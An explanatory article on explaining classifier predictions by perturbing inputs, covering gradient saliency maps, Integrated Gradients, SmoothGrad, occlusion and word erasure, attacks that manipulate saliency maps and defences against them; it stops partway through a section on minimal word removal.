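# Explaining a Model's Prediction by Changing Its Input: Saliency Maps, Erasure and Input Influence

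## What does it mean to explain a prediction by changing the input?

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as "dog" or "refuse". A modern neural network calculates its prediction using millions of numbers or more, and nobody can find the reason for the prediction by reading them. Researchers can instead change part of the input, observe how the output changes, and infer which parts of the input the prediction depended on. The result may be a heat map over a photograph, a ranking of the words in a film review, or a number for each entry in a credit file.

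Explaining a prediction by changing the input starts with a trained model, which is a fixed function. Training sets its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and afterward an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input. We write the function as $f$ and its input as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where each $x_i$ is one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, a word, or an applicant's income. The test point is the input whose prediction we want to explain. Because $f$ stays fixed, any difference between its output at the test point and its output at an altered copy must come from the alteration.

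Changing the input gives good evidence about the model but poor evidence about the world. Raising the income figure in a loan file shows how the model responds to that figure, but not what would happen to an applicant who really earned more, because their savings and address might change too. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against confusing the two. A claim about causes in the world needs assumptions about how the data arose, which people who publish such explanations rarely state.

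### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A classifier with several classes first computes a class score $S_c$ for each class $c$ (another name for it is a logit). The softmax function then turns the scores into class probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The probabilities add up to one, and $P_c$ serves as the model's confidence in class $c$. Each probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so explaining a class's probability can give a different result from explaining its score. Suppose a model gives a photograph scores of 2 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat", so that the probability of "dog" is 0.67. Someone then paints over the snow in the background, which lowers the wolf score to −1 and the cat score to −2 but leaves the dog score at 2. The probability of "dog" rises to 0.94, so the snow had a large effect on the probability of "dog" but none on its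 score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the score when they searched for images typical of a class, because one can raise a class probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

The partial derivative of an output with respect to $x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ alone changes by a tiny amount. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.001 raises the score by 0.004, the derivative is about 4. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the features. The sign of each derivative shows whether increasing that feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and its size shows how steeply. The list has more than 150,000 entries for a colour image 224 pixels square.

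Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the whole list in a single backward pass, but it requires access to the model's parameters. Someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs must run the model again for every change, which can be slow. Abhishek and Kamath (2022) report in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* that one careful method of removing image patches took 70 minutes on average to explain a prediction of VGG-16, a standard image network.

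The choice between score and probability carries over to gradients. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum is the average of the class scores' derivatives, weighted by probability. When $P_c$ is close to 1, this average nearly equals $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, so the bracket is close to zero. A very confident model's probability can therefore hardly change with any pixel even when its score changes strongly with many of them.

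### Nudging, removing and searching

"Which features mattered?" can mean at least three things, and a very simple model is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the class score is $S = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the test point is $(0.1, 4)$, which gives a score of 2.3.

The gradient measures how much the score changes per small change in each feature. Here it is $(3, 0.5)$, so the score is six times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$.

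If zero stands for "absent", removing $x_1$ lowers the model's output by 0.3 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2, so by this measure $x_2$ has far more influence.

We can search for the input that would make the model most confident of the class. A linear score has no maximum, so the search needs a bound on the size of the input. Among all inputs of length 1, the best is roughly $(0.99, 0.16)$, which points in the direction of the weights. The result is a new input that does not depend on the test point, so it is the same whichever prediction we want to explain.

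All three calculations are correct. The statement "$x_1$ is the important feature" is simply unfinished until someone adds which question it answers.

For a linear score, multiplying the derivative with respect to a feature by the feature's distance from zero gives the effect of removing that feature. This does not work for curved functions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) describe three clusters of points side by side, the middle one belonging to one class and the outer two to another. Only the horizontal coordinate affects the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the class probability is at its peak, so the gradient is zero in every direction, even though a long move to the left or right would change the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives in such cases. These identify the horizontal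 direction, but they do not help where the probability is completely flat.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, regard this as a general weakness of plain gradients, which describe how the output behaves at one input value but not over a range. The criticism is fair, but nudging an input has one advantage over removing it, because nobody has to decide what "absent" means.

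### Where the methods came from

Removal is the oldest of these ideas. In 1992 Suermondt measured how far the conclusion of a probabilistic expert system shifted when one piece of evidence was left out. The best-known early measure, permutation importance, comes from statistics. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) describes it for classifiers made of many decision trees that vote. For each tree, Breiman took the data rows not used to train it, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and ran them through the tree again. He then counted how much more often the forest's vote was wrong. In data on how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error in telling Republicans from Democrats.

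Permutation importance measures effects on a model's accuracy over a whole data set, so it doesn't explain individual predictions. Breiman also noticed that it is hard to interpret when variables carry overlapping information. In a diabetes data set, variable 8 ranked second in permutation importance, but adding it to a forest that used only the top variable reduced the error from 29.7% to just 29.4%. Adding variable 6 instead, which ranked lower, reduced the error to 26.4%.

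In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced a method that keeps a trained network's weights fixed and searches for the input of a given size that most strongly activates a chosen unit. The same year, Baehrens and colleagues (published in a journal in 2010) introduced a method for explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability at the test point, which measures how small changes to the input would affect that probability.

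Their examples show that a single ranking of inputs for a whole data set would miss differences between cases. In a classic set of flower measurements, smaller petals distinguish a specimen of *Iris setosa* from *Iris versicolor*, while larger petals distinguish a specimen of *Iris virginica*. In a model that predicted whether chemicals cause mutations, a group of atoms called an epoxide generally raised the predicted probability. For steroids, however, almost all the corresponding gradients were just below zero, consistent with toxicologists' earlier finding that steroids are immune to this effect.

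In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a large image classifier at one photograph and displayed it as a saliency map. They also searched for an image with a high class score. Around the same time, Zeiler and Fergus covered one patch of a photograph after another with a grey square to see how the prediction changed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words and internal units in models that process text. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replaced attributes of a person with random draws to see how much each affected a decision. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, looked for attributes that influence a model through related attributes.

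*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the papers by Simonyan, Li, Datta, Adler and their colleagues as work that perturbs the test point to see how the prediction changes. It contrasts this work with its own approach, which traces a prediction back to the training data. The description fits some of the four papers better than others. A gradient involves a perturbation only in the limit, and Adler and colleagues alter an entire data set rather than a single test point, then measure the model's accuracy. All four papers keep the model fixed while changing its inputs or, in some of Li's experiments, its internal values.

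### Four choices behind every method

Explaining a prediction by changing the input requires choosing what to change, what to replace it with, which output to measure and how to combine the effects. Datta and colleagues drew up a similar list for their own measures. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) treated the first two as one choice and described 26 published methods in these terms. By recombining the choices, they produced more than 60 new methods. They covered only methods that remove features, but the same choices can describe a gradient if the replacement is the old value plus a vanishingly small amount.

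| Work | What changes | Replacement | Output watched | How effects combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breiman | one variable in a data set | values from other rows | error rate | one variable at a time |
| Baehrens and colleagues | each feature of the test point | old value plus a tiny step | class probability | one derivative per feature |
| Li and colleagues | one dimension of a word's vector | zero | log-likelihood of the correct label | average over examples |
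| Datta and colleagues | one attribute or a set of them | independent random draws | chance of a given decision | average over sets of attributes |

The replacement causes the most trouble. A function of $d$ inputs needs $d$ values, so a feature can never just be missing. One could retrain the model without the feature, as some researchers did before 2009, but a retrained model is a different function, and its behaviour need not match that of the original. The alternative is to fill the gap. Let $x_S$ be the features that keep their values. Sarpong and Commey list three common ways to define the output when only $x_S$ is present:

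- a fixed baseline $x'$, which gives $f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})$;
- an average over values drawn without regard to $x_S$, which gives $E[f(x_S, X'_{\text{rest}})]$;
- an average over values that go together with $x_S$ in the data, which gives $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

The two averages agree in general only if the features are independent of each other. Suppose a table records each temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model uses only the Celsius column. Replacing the Celsius value with one from a random row changes the output. Replacing it with a value that fits the Fahrenheit column restores the original number, so the output stays the same. Covert and colleagues argue for the second kind of average, reasoning that only it respects the standard axioms of probability. That is a reasonable argument if the goal is to learn what information lies behind a prediction. But the random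 row better shows which column the model uses, even though it creates impossible records with two different temperatures.

This kind of explanation can track changes in a class score, a class probability or a measure of error. Measuring error requires knowing the right answer, but it can show that a feature makes the prediction worse. Li and colleagues, for example, found words whose erasure improved the model's prediction.

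The effects of removing individual features are hard to combine when the features work together. For example, if a model outputs $x_1 x_2$ and zero means "absent", then removing either feature at $(1, 1)$ takes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature seems responsible for the whole output, and the two effects add up to twice the output. Some methods remove features in every possible combination and average the results, but 20 features have more than a million subsets. Other methods remove only one feature at a time, or report a small set of features that together make most of the difference.

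Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and these assumptions matter in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Such disagreement does not require a large model. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network whose output is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$$

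The output equals the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. One hidden unit, $h = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, is enough to compute it, with $f = 1 - h$. At the test point $(1, 1)$, the output is 1. Although this function is simple enough to work out by hand, the methods give different answers for how much $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter at that point.

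## Which pixels does a class score respond to most?

To find the pixels of a photograph that a class score responds to, one can differentiate the score with respect to every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues justified this by starting from a model where the answer is obvious, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as one list of numbers, $w_c$ holds a weight for each number, and $b_c$ is a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a strong effect on the score. The weights are the same for every image, so one map would serve for all of them.

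A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but very close to a given image it behaves almost like one. The first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function near a point with the flat one that touches it there. At a photograph $I_0$ this gives

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The derivatives at $I_0$ now serve as the weights, and they differ between photographs. The resulting map therefore applies to only one photograph, unlike the images that Simonyan and colleagues generated to represent a whole class. The map shows which pixels need the least change to move the score the most. The distance from $I_0$ over which the approximation holds depends on the network, and the derivation does not specify it.

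### From derivatives to a picture

One backward pass yields all the derivatives. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 has a saliency of 0.7, the largest absolute value. The map drops the sign, so a bright spot may mark a pixel that would lower the score if brightened. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest that the sign in these photographs depends on context, since a ball has negative derivatives if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

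Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the bright areas coincide with the object. They entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC), where a program makes five guesses for each image, each with a class and a box around the object. They had trained their network on 1.2 million images that had class labels but no boxes. For each of the five most likely classes, they computed a map and took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation algorithm then used these colours to divide the image into foreground and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

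The method had an error of 46.4% without learning from boxes. The winner, which did learn from them, had 29.9%, and the team's own 2012 entry, an older kind of system that also learned from boxes, had 50.0% on the same data. An error of 46.4% is a good result for a by-product of classification, and the map may locate objects better than the figure suggests, because a guess with the wrong class counts as an error however good its box is. The network's five guesses missed the right class on 17.7% of validation images. But the result also depends partly on the colour segmentation, which Simonyan and colleagues added because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

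The test also assumes that a good map lies on the object. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a classifier may properly use the surroundings too. For an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, their own method highlighted part of the leaf. A map that highlights the background may therefore be correct if the model uses the background.

### The link to deconvolutional networks

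*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes another way to trace a unit's activity back to the pixels. Its deconvolutional network starts from the activity of one unit, sets the rest of that layer to zero, and runs the original network's operations in reverse. Where the original network kept only the largest value in each small region, the reverse pass puts that value back where it came from. It also applies the original filters, flipped.

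Simonyan and colleagues showed that backpropagation performs exactly both of these steps when it computes a gradient. The two methods differ at the ReLU, the operation $\max(0, x)$ that most image networks of the time applied after each filter. Let $X$ be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it in the backward pass.

| Method | Signal that passes back through the ReLU |
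|---|---|
| Gradient | $R$ if $X > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $X > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |

A layer's values are never negative after a ReLU, so Zeiler and Fergus chose their rule to keep the reconstruction positive too. Guided backpropagation, a later method, combines the two conditions and produces very crisp pictures. But as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, discarding negative signals can hide the inputs that count against a class.

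Blocking negative signals can hide other inputs as well. In the running example, $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) = 1 - h$, the output at (0.2, 0.3) is 0.5. The gradient there is (1, 1), which is right, since raising either input raises the output by the same amount. But the signal that reaches the hidden unit $h$ on the backward pass is −1, so the deconvolutional rule and guided backpropagation both block it and give zero for both inputs.

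### Saturation

The gradient also fails at the test point (1, 1). The inputs sum to 2, well past the level at which the output stops rising, so a tiny change to either input doesn't change the output, and both derivatives are zero. Yet without the inputs, the output would be 0 instead of 1. Because of this effect, called saturation, a network that can classify a picture confidently from only some of the evidence in it can have small derivatives at exactly the pixels that determined the classification.

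A common first repair is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product, called gradient times input, as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero. At (1, 1), the product is still (0, 0) because the gradient there is zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also has drawbacks. Smilkov and colleagues note that a pixel with the value 0 always has a product of 0, so if 0 encodes black, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background. Some of the map's added sharpness may come from the photograph itself. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input. As the input passes 10, the product jumps from 0 to 10, although the output has barely risen above 0.

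SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, addresses a different fault, the speckled look of gradient maps. They followed the derivatives for one pixel while moving the image along a path so short that its two ends look identical. The derivatives swung widely, by amounts comparable to the largest entry in the whole gradient. They concluded that the value at a single point means less than a local average, and proposed

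$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $M_c$ is the ordinary gradient map and each $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh draw of random noise. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, on 200 images, and they left open whether the speckle is an error or a true picture of a network that really does depend on scattered pixels.

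Averaging helps with saturation only if the noise moves some samples to where the gradient isn't zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each input, about one sample in 5,000 around the point (1, 1) has a sum below 1, so SmoothGrad gives each input a score of roughly 0.0002.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by looking at the whole way from a baseline to the test point. They began with a requirement they call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this rule wherever the function has gone flat. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the test point $x$ and multiplies it by the distance covered:

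$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the running example with baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The sum of the inputs is below 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$, so both derivatives are 1 up to that point and 0 after it. Each derivative averages one half along the line, and multiplying by the distance each input moves, which is 1, gives each input an attribution of one half. The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the two ends. This property is called completeness, and it holds for Integrated Gradients in general because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total rise. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

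Other paths also satisfy completeness. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_1$, and the opposite order gives it all to $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The proof does not cover methods that average over several paths. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the line. Averaging over the two orders attributes half the output to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

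The baseline matters at least as much as the path. If the path in the running example starts at (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), the output is already 1 and the function is flat along the whole path, so both attributions are zero. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline. Black pixels in the photograph then get no credit again, because their values don't change along the path.

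### A shift that the probabilities do not show

All these maps can be built on a class score, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise an objection to doing so. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to the score of every class. The softmax function gives

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

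so every probability stays exactly as it was, for every input. But the gradient of each score changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything.

Suppose a model with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores "dog" as $3x_1$ and "wolf" as 0. The gradient of the dog score is (3, 0). Adding $5x_2$ to both scores changes that gradient to (3, 5), so a saliency map now ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_2$ doesn't affect the prediction because it shifts both scores equally. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) made this kind of change to the image network VGG19.

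*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* computed heat maps from the altered network's scores and from its probabilities. The heat maps from the scores highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those from the probabilities did not change.

A map of the class score can therefore show something that is true of the score but not of the prediction. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly constrain $g$. One remedy is to explain the difference between two scores, such as dog minus wolf, because $g$ cancels. It also cancels in the gradient of a class probability. The objection does not apply to the original form of Integrated Gradients, because Sundararajan and colleagues defined it for an output between 0 and 1.

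However, when the model is very confident, the gradients of its probabilities are close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that arbitrary effects of training can then dominate the small gradient that remains. They also show that a tiny, rapid ripple in the training loss can corrupt its gradient. A ripple that changes the loss by at most 0.001 can change a derivative by 10 if it oscillates fast enough.

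If score gradients can be arbitrary, why do they usually look sensible? Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra training term that made the scores fit the distribution of real images better in some networks and worse in others. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how well accuracy held up. It held up better with maps from the better-fitting networks. Those maps even identified the pixels an ordinary network could do without better than that network's own gradients did. This supports the proposal, but it is a problem for anyone using a map to learn what is peculiar to one network, because much of the map seems to reflect the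 images.

Srinivas and Fleuret's advice against using score gradients at all goes further than the practical evidence. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients did better on scores than on probabilities, while the results for plain gradients fluctuated between the two. Score maps may be good enough for someone who trained the network themselves, but an auditor should not rely on them if the network comes from someone with a reason to hide something.

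### Small changes to the image

The shift alters only the model. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered the image instead. They looked for a change too small to see that would keep the predicted label but alter the map as much as possible. Their search took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the old map and the new one, and never moved any pixel value by more than a fixed limit.

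They tried this on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline. Even after random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000, on average. The deliberate changes altered the maps far more. In one case they moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

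The figure for random noise exaggerates how much the maps changed. It covers only the thousand highest-ranked pixels, about 2% of such an image, and small changes easily alter which pixels rank highest. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the deliberate changes substantially altered the overall shape of the maps, while random changes did not.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map freely. They minimised

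$$\|m(x_{\text{adv}}) - m^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)\|^2$$

over altered images $x_{\text{adv}}$, where $m$ is the map, $m^t$ is the map the attacker wants, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly the network's outputs must stay the same. A photograph of a dog acquired the map of a cat. Another image acquired a map that spelled out a message announcing the manipulation. This worked for six explanation methods, on 100 images each, with no change of label and a typical change in the output of about 0.001.

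### Why curvature permits it

A gradient map can change quickly only where the gradient itself does, that is, where the function is curved. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives. A weighted sum has $H = 0$, so its map never changes. The running example shows the opposite extreme. At (0.49, 0.49) the output is 0.98 and the gradient is (1, 1). At (0.51, 0.51) the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). The output has moved by 0.02 and the map has vanished, because there is a kink between the two points. A large ReLU network has an enormous number of such kinks.

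Small changes to each pixel can also alter the map more when the image has more pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a score of the form $q(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum passed through a curved function $q$. When the input changes by $\delta$, the map's relative change is $w^\top\delta \cdot q''/q'$. If an attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For 150,000 equal weights in a vector of length 1, that sum is about 387, so changing each pixel value by 0.01 moves the weighted sum by almost 4.

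In this simple model, the prediction would change too, but in a deep network the gradient can change direction while the score stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues picture all the images with the same score as a surface, with the gradient perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. They proved that this change is at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it.

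Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that the instability lies in the network rather than the calculation. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that measures of stability should separate the network's instability from the explanation method's, since otherwise a method that accurately explains a badly trained network is blamed for the network's faults. This distinction is of little help to a doctor who wants to know where to take a biopsy.

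### Defences

If kinks are the trouble, one can round them off. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU, when computing the explanation only, with the smooth function

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Their bound on the swing of the gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller value gives a steadier map. With $\beta$ around 1 they largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images, at the cost of a single forward and backward pass. For a network with one layer they proved that this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise and unlimited samples.

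In the running example with $\beta = 1$, each derivative is about 0.505 at (0.49, 0.49) and 0.495 at (0.51, 0.51), so the derivatives no longer jump between these points. At (1, 1) each is 0.27, so the saturated inputs show up in the map again. However, the map now describes a smoothed copy of the network, not the function that made the prediction.

Other researchers adapt adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to increase its error as much as possible, so that the training also penalises large changes in the saliency map. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) points out that this does not guarantee that the map will stay stable under every change an attacker might make.

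Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for individual pixels. They compute a map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image and mark whether each pixel ranks in the top $K$ percent. If they establish with high confidence that more than 75% of all such copies would agree about a pixel, its status in the smoothed map provably cannot change under any alteration of the image up to a certain size. Otherwise they leave the pixel undecided.

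They applied this to 12 methods and five ImageNet networks. At the level of input pixels, almost no pixels were certified for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The best results came from RISE, which covers the image with many random masks and records the output, and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backward through the layers by fixed rules. A certified map can still be uninformative. Gradient maps taken at the last layer of one network were very stable because they showed nearly the same grid pattern every time, and they located objects no better than chance.

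The guarantee is also narrow, covering only changes with a total length of up to 0.10 across all pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, the changes of 8 brightness levels that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed have a length of about 12, more than a hundred times that limit.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) derived a bound on how much a gradient map can change when the input changes. For a one-layer model, the change in the map is at most the curvature times the squared length of the weights times the change in the input. They derived a similar bound for Integrated Gradients. To lower the curvature, they combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the values inside an early layer. On three sets of small or medium-sized images, the maps became sparser and were more stable when noise was added to the input.

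The gains came with a large drop in accuracy. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 66.6%. Adversarial training also worsened a second measure of stability, which relates changes in the map to changes in the scores. The blur reversed some of this harm, but the ordinary networks still did best on all three data sets.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they trusted the classification given the map. The average rating was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.14 for those with adversarial training and blur. The latter were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from the study's two data sets.

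## What happens when part of the input is erased?

Erasing part of an input is a much larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. These probabilities form a map, with low values where the square hid something the prediction depended on.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the most active filter in the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel. Looking only at the filter would therefore have given the wrong idea of which part of the car mattered most to the prediction.

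The test takes many runs of the network, since a square 64 pixels wide, moved 8 pixels at a time over a photograph 224 pixels wide, has 441 positions. The result also depends on the size of the square, because a small one may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it.

### Erasing dimensions, units and words

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to networks that process text. Such a network represents each word as a vector, which in these experiments was a list of 50 numbers learned from a large collection of text. They set one dimension of the vectors to zero, or one hidden unit, or removed a whole word. They measured the damage with the negative log-likelihood of the correct label,

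$$\ell = -\log P(\text{correct label})$$

which is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as its probability falls. The importance of a dimension, unit or word $d$ is the relative change in $\ell$ when $d$ is absent, averaged over a set of examples $E$:

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{\ell(e, \neg d) - \ell(e)}{\ell(e)}$$

The paper prints the two terms of the numerator in the opposite order, which would give harmful erasures negative scores and prevent any score from exceeding 1. But Li and colleagues report a score of 104 for the word "masterpiece", so their results follow the order given here, in which a positive score means that the erasure was harmful.

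Suppose erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5. Then $\ell$ rises from 0.105 to 0.693, and the score is (0.693 − 0.105) / 0.105, or about 5.6. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 is also 40 percentage points but scores only 2.3, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.9 scores 9.5. The measure therefore gives high scores to erasures that weaken confident predictions.

Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight tasks, such as identifying a word's part of speech or predicting how common it is. With GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both, importance spread across the other dimensions. Both dimensions track word frequency. The size of a word's value in dimension 31 explains 55% of the variation in frequency, and the size of its value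 in dimension 26 explains 27%.

Yet the networks did almost as well when retrained without the two dimensions. Accuracy on parts of speech was 91.2% with them and 91.4% without. The clearest loss was in predicting word frequency itself, where the error rose from 0.349 to 0.413. A high importance score shows what one trained network relies on, but a network trained without that dimension may get the same information from other dimensions.

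Li and colleagues erased whole words from film reviews and compared three networks. A plain recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and updates a running summary. An LSTM adds gates that control what the summary keeps, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence in both directions. The table gives the importance scores for five words.

| Erased word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
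|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help an LSTM focus on words that express sentiment. This is plausible, but the table may exaggerate the difference in focus. The bidirectional LSTM was the most accurate of the three models, with 52.6% on five grades of sentiment against 45.3% for the plain network. If it was also more confident when it was right, dividing by $\ell$ would raise its scores even for the same fall in probability.

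A negative score means that erasing the word improves the model's prediction. The lowest possible score is −1, and "revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. Erasing a word gives that score if, for example, the correct label's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.79. Other misleading words were "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The model seems to have processed these words in their usual sense without accounting for how the sentence changed it.

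### The fewest words that change the prediction

Scores for single words do not show which words together hold a prediction in place. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal from a text $e$ changes the label $L$ that the model gives it:

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

A review of 120 words has about $10^{36}$ possible sets of words to remove, which is too many to try. They instead trained a second model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's choices to increase a numerical reward. For each word in the text, the second model selects whether to remove it. The original classifier, which stays fixed, then labels what is left. The reward is $1/|D|$ if the label changes and 0 otherwise, so changing the label by removing two words gives a reward of 0.5, and changing it by removing ten gives 0.1.

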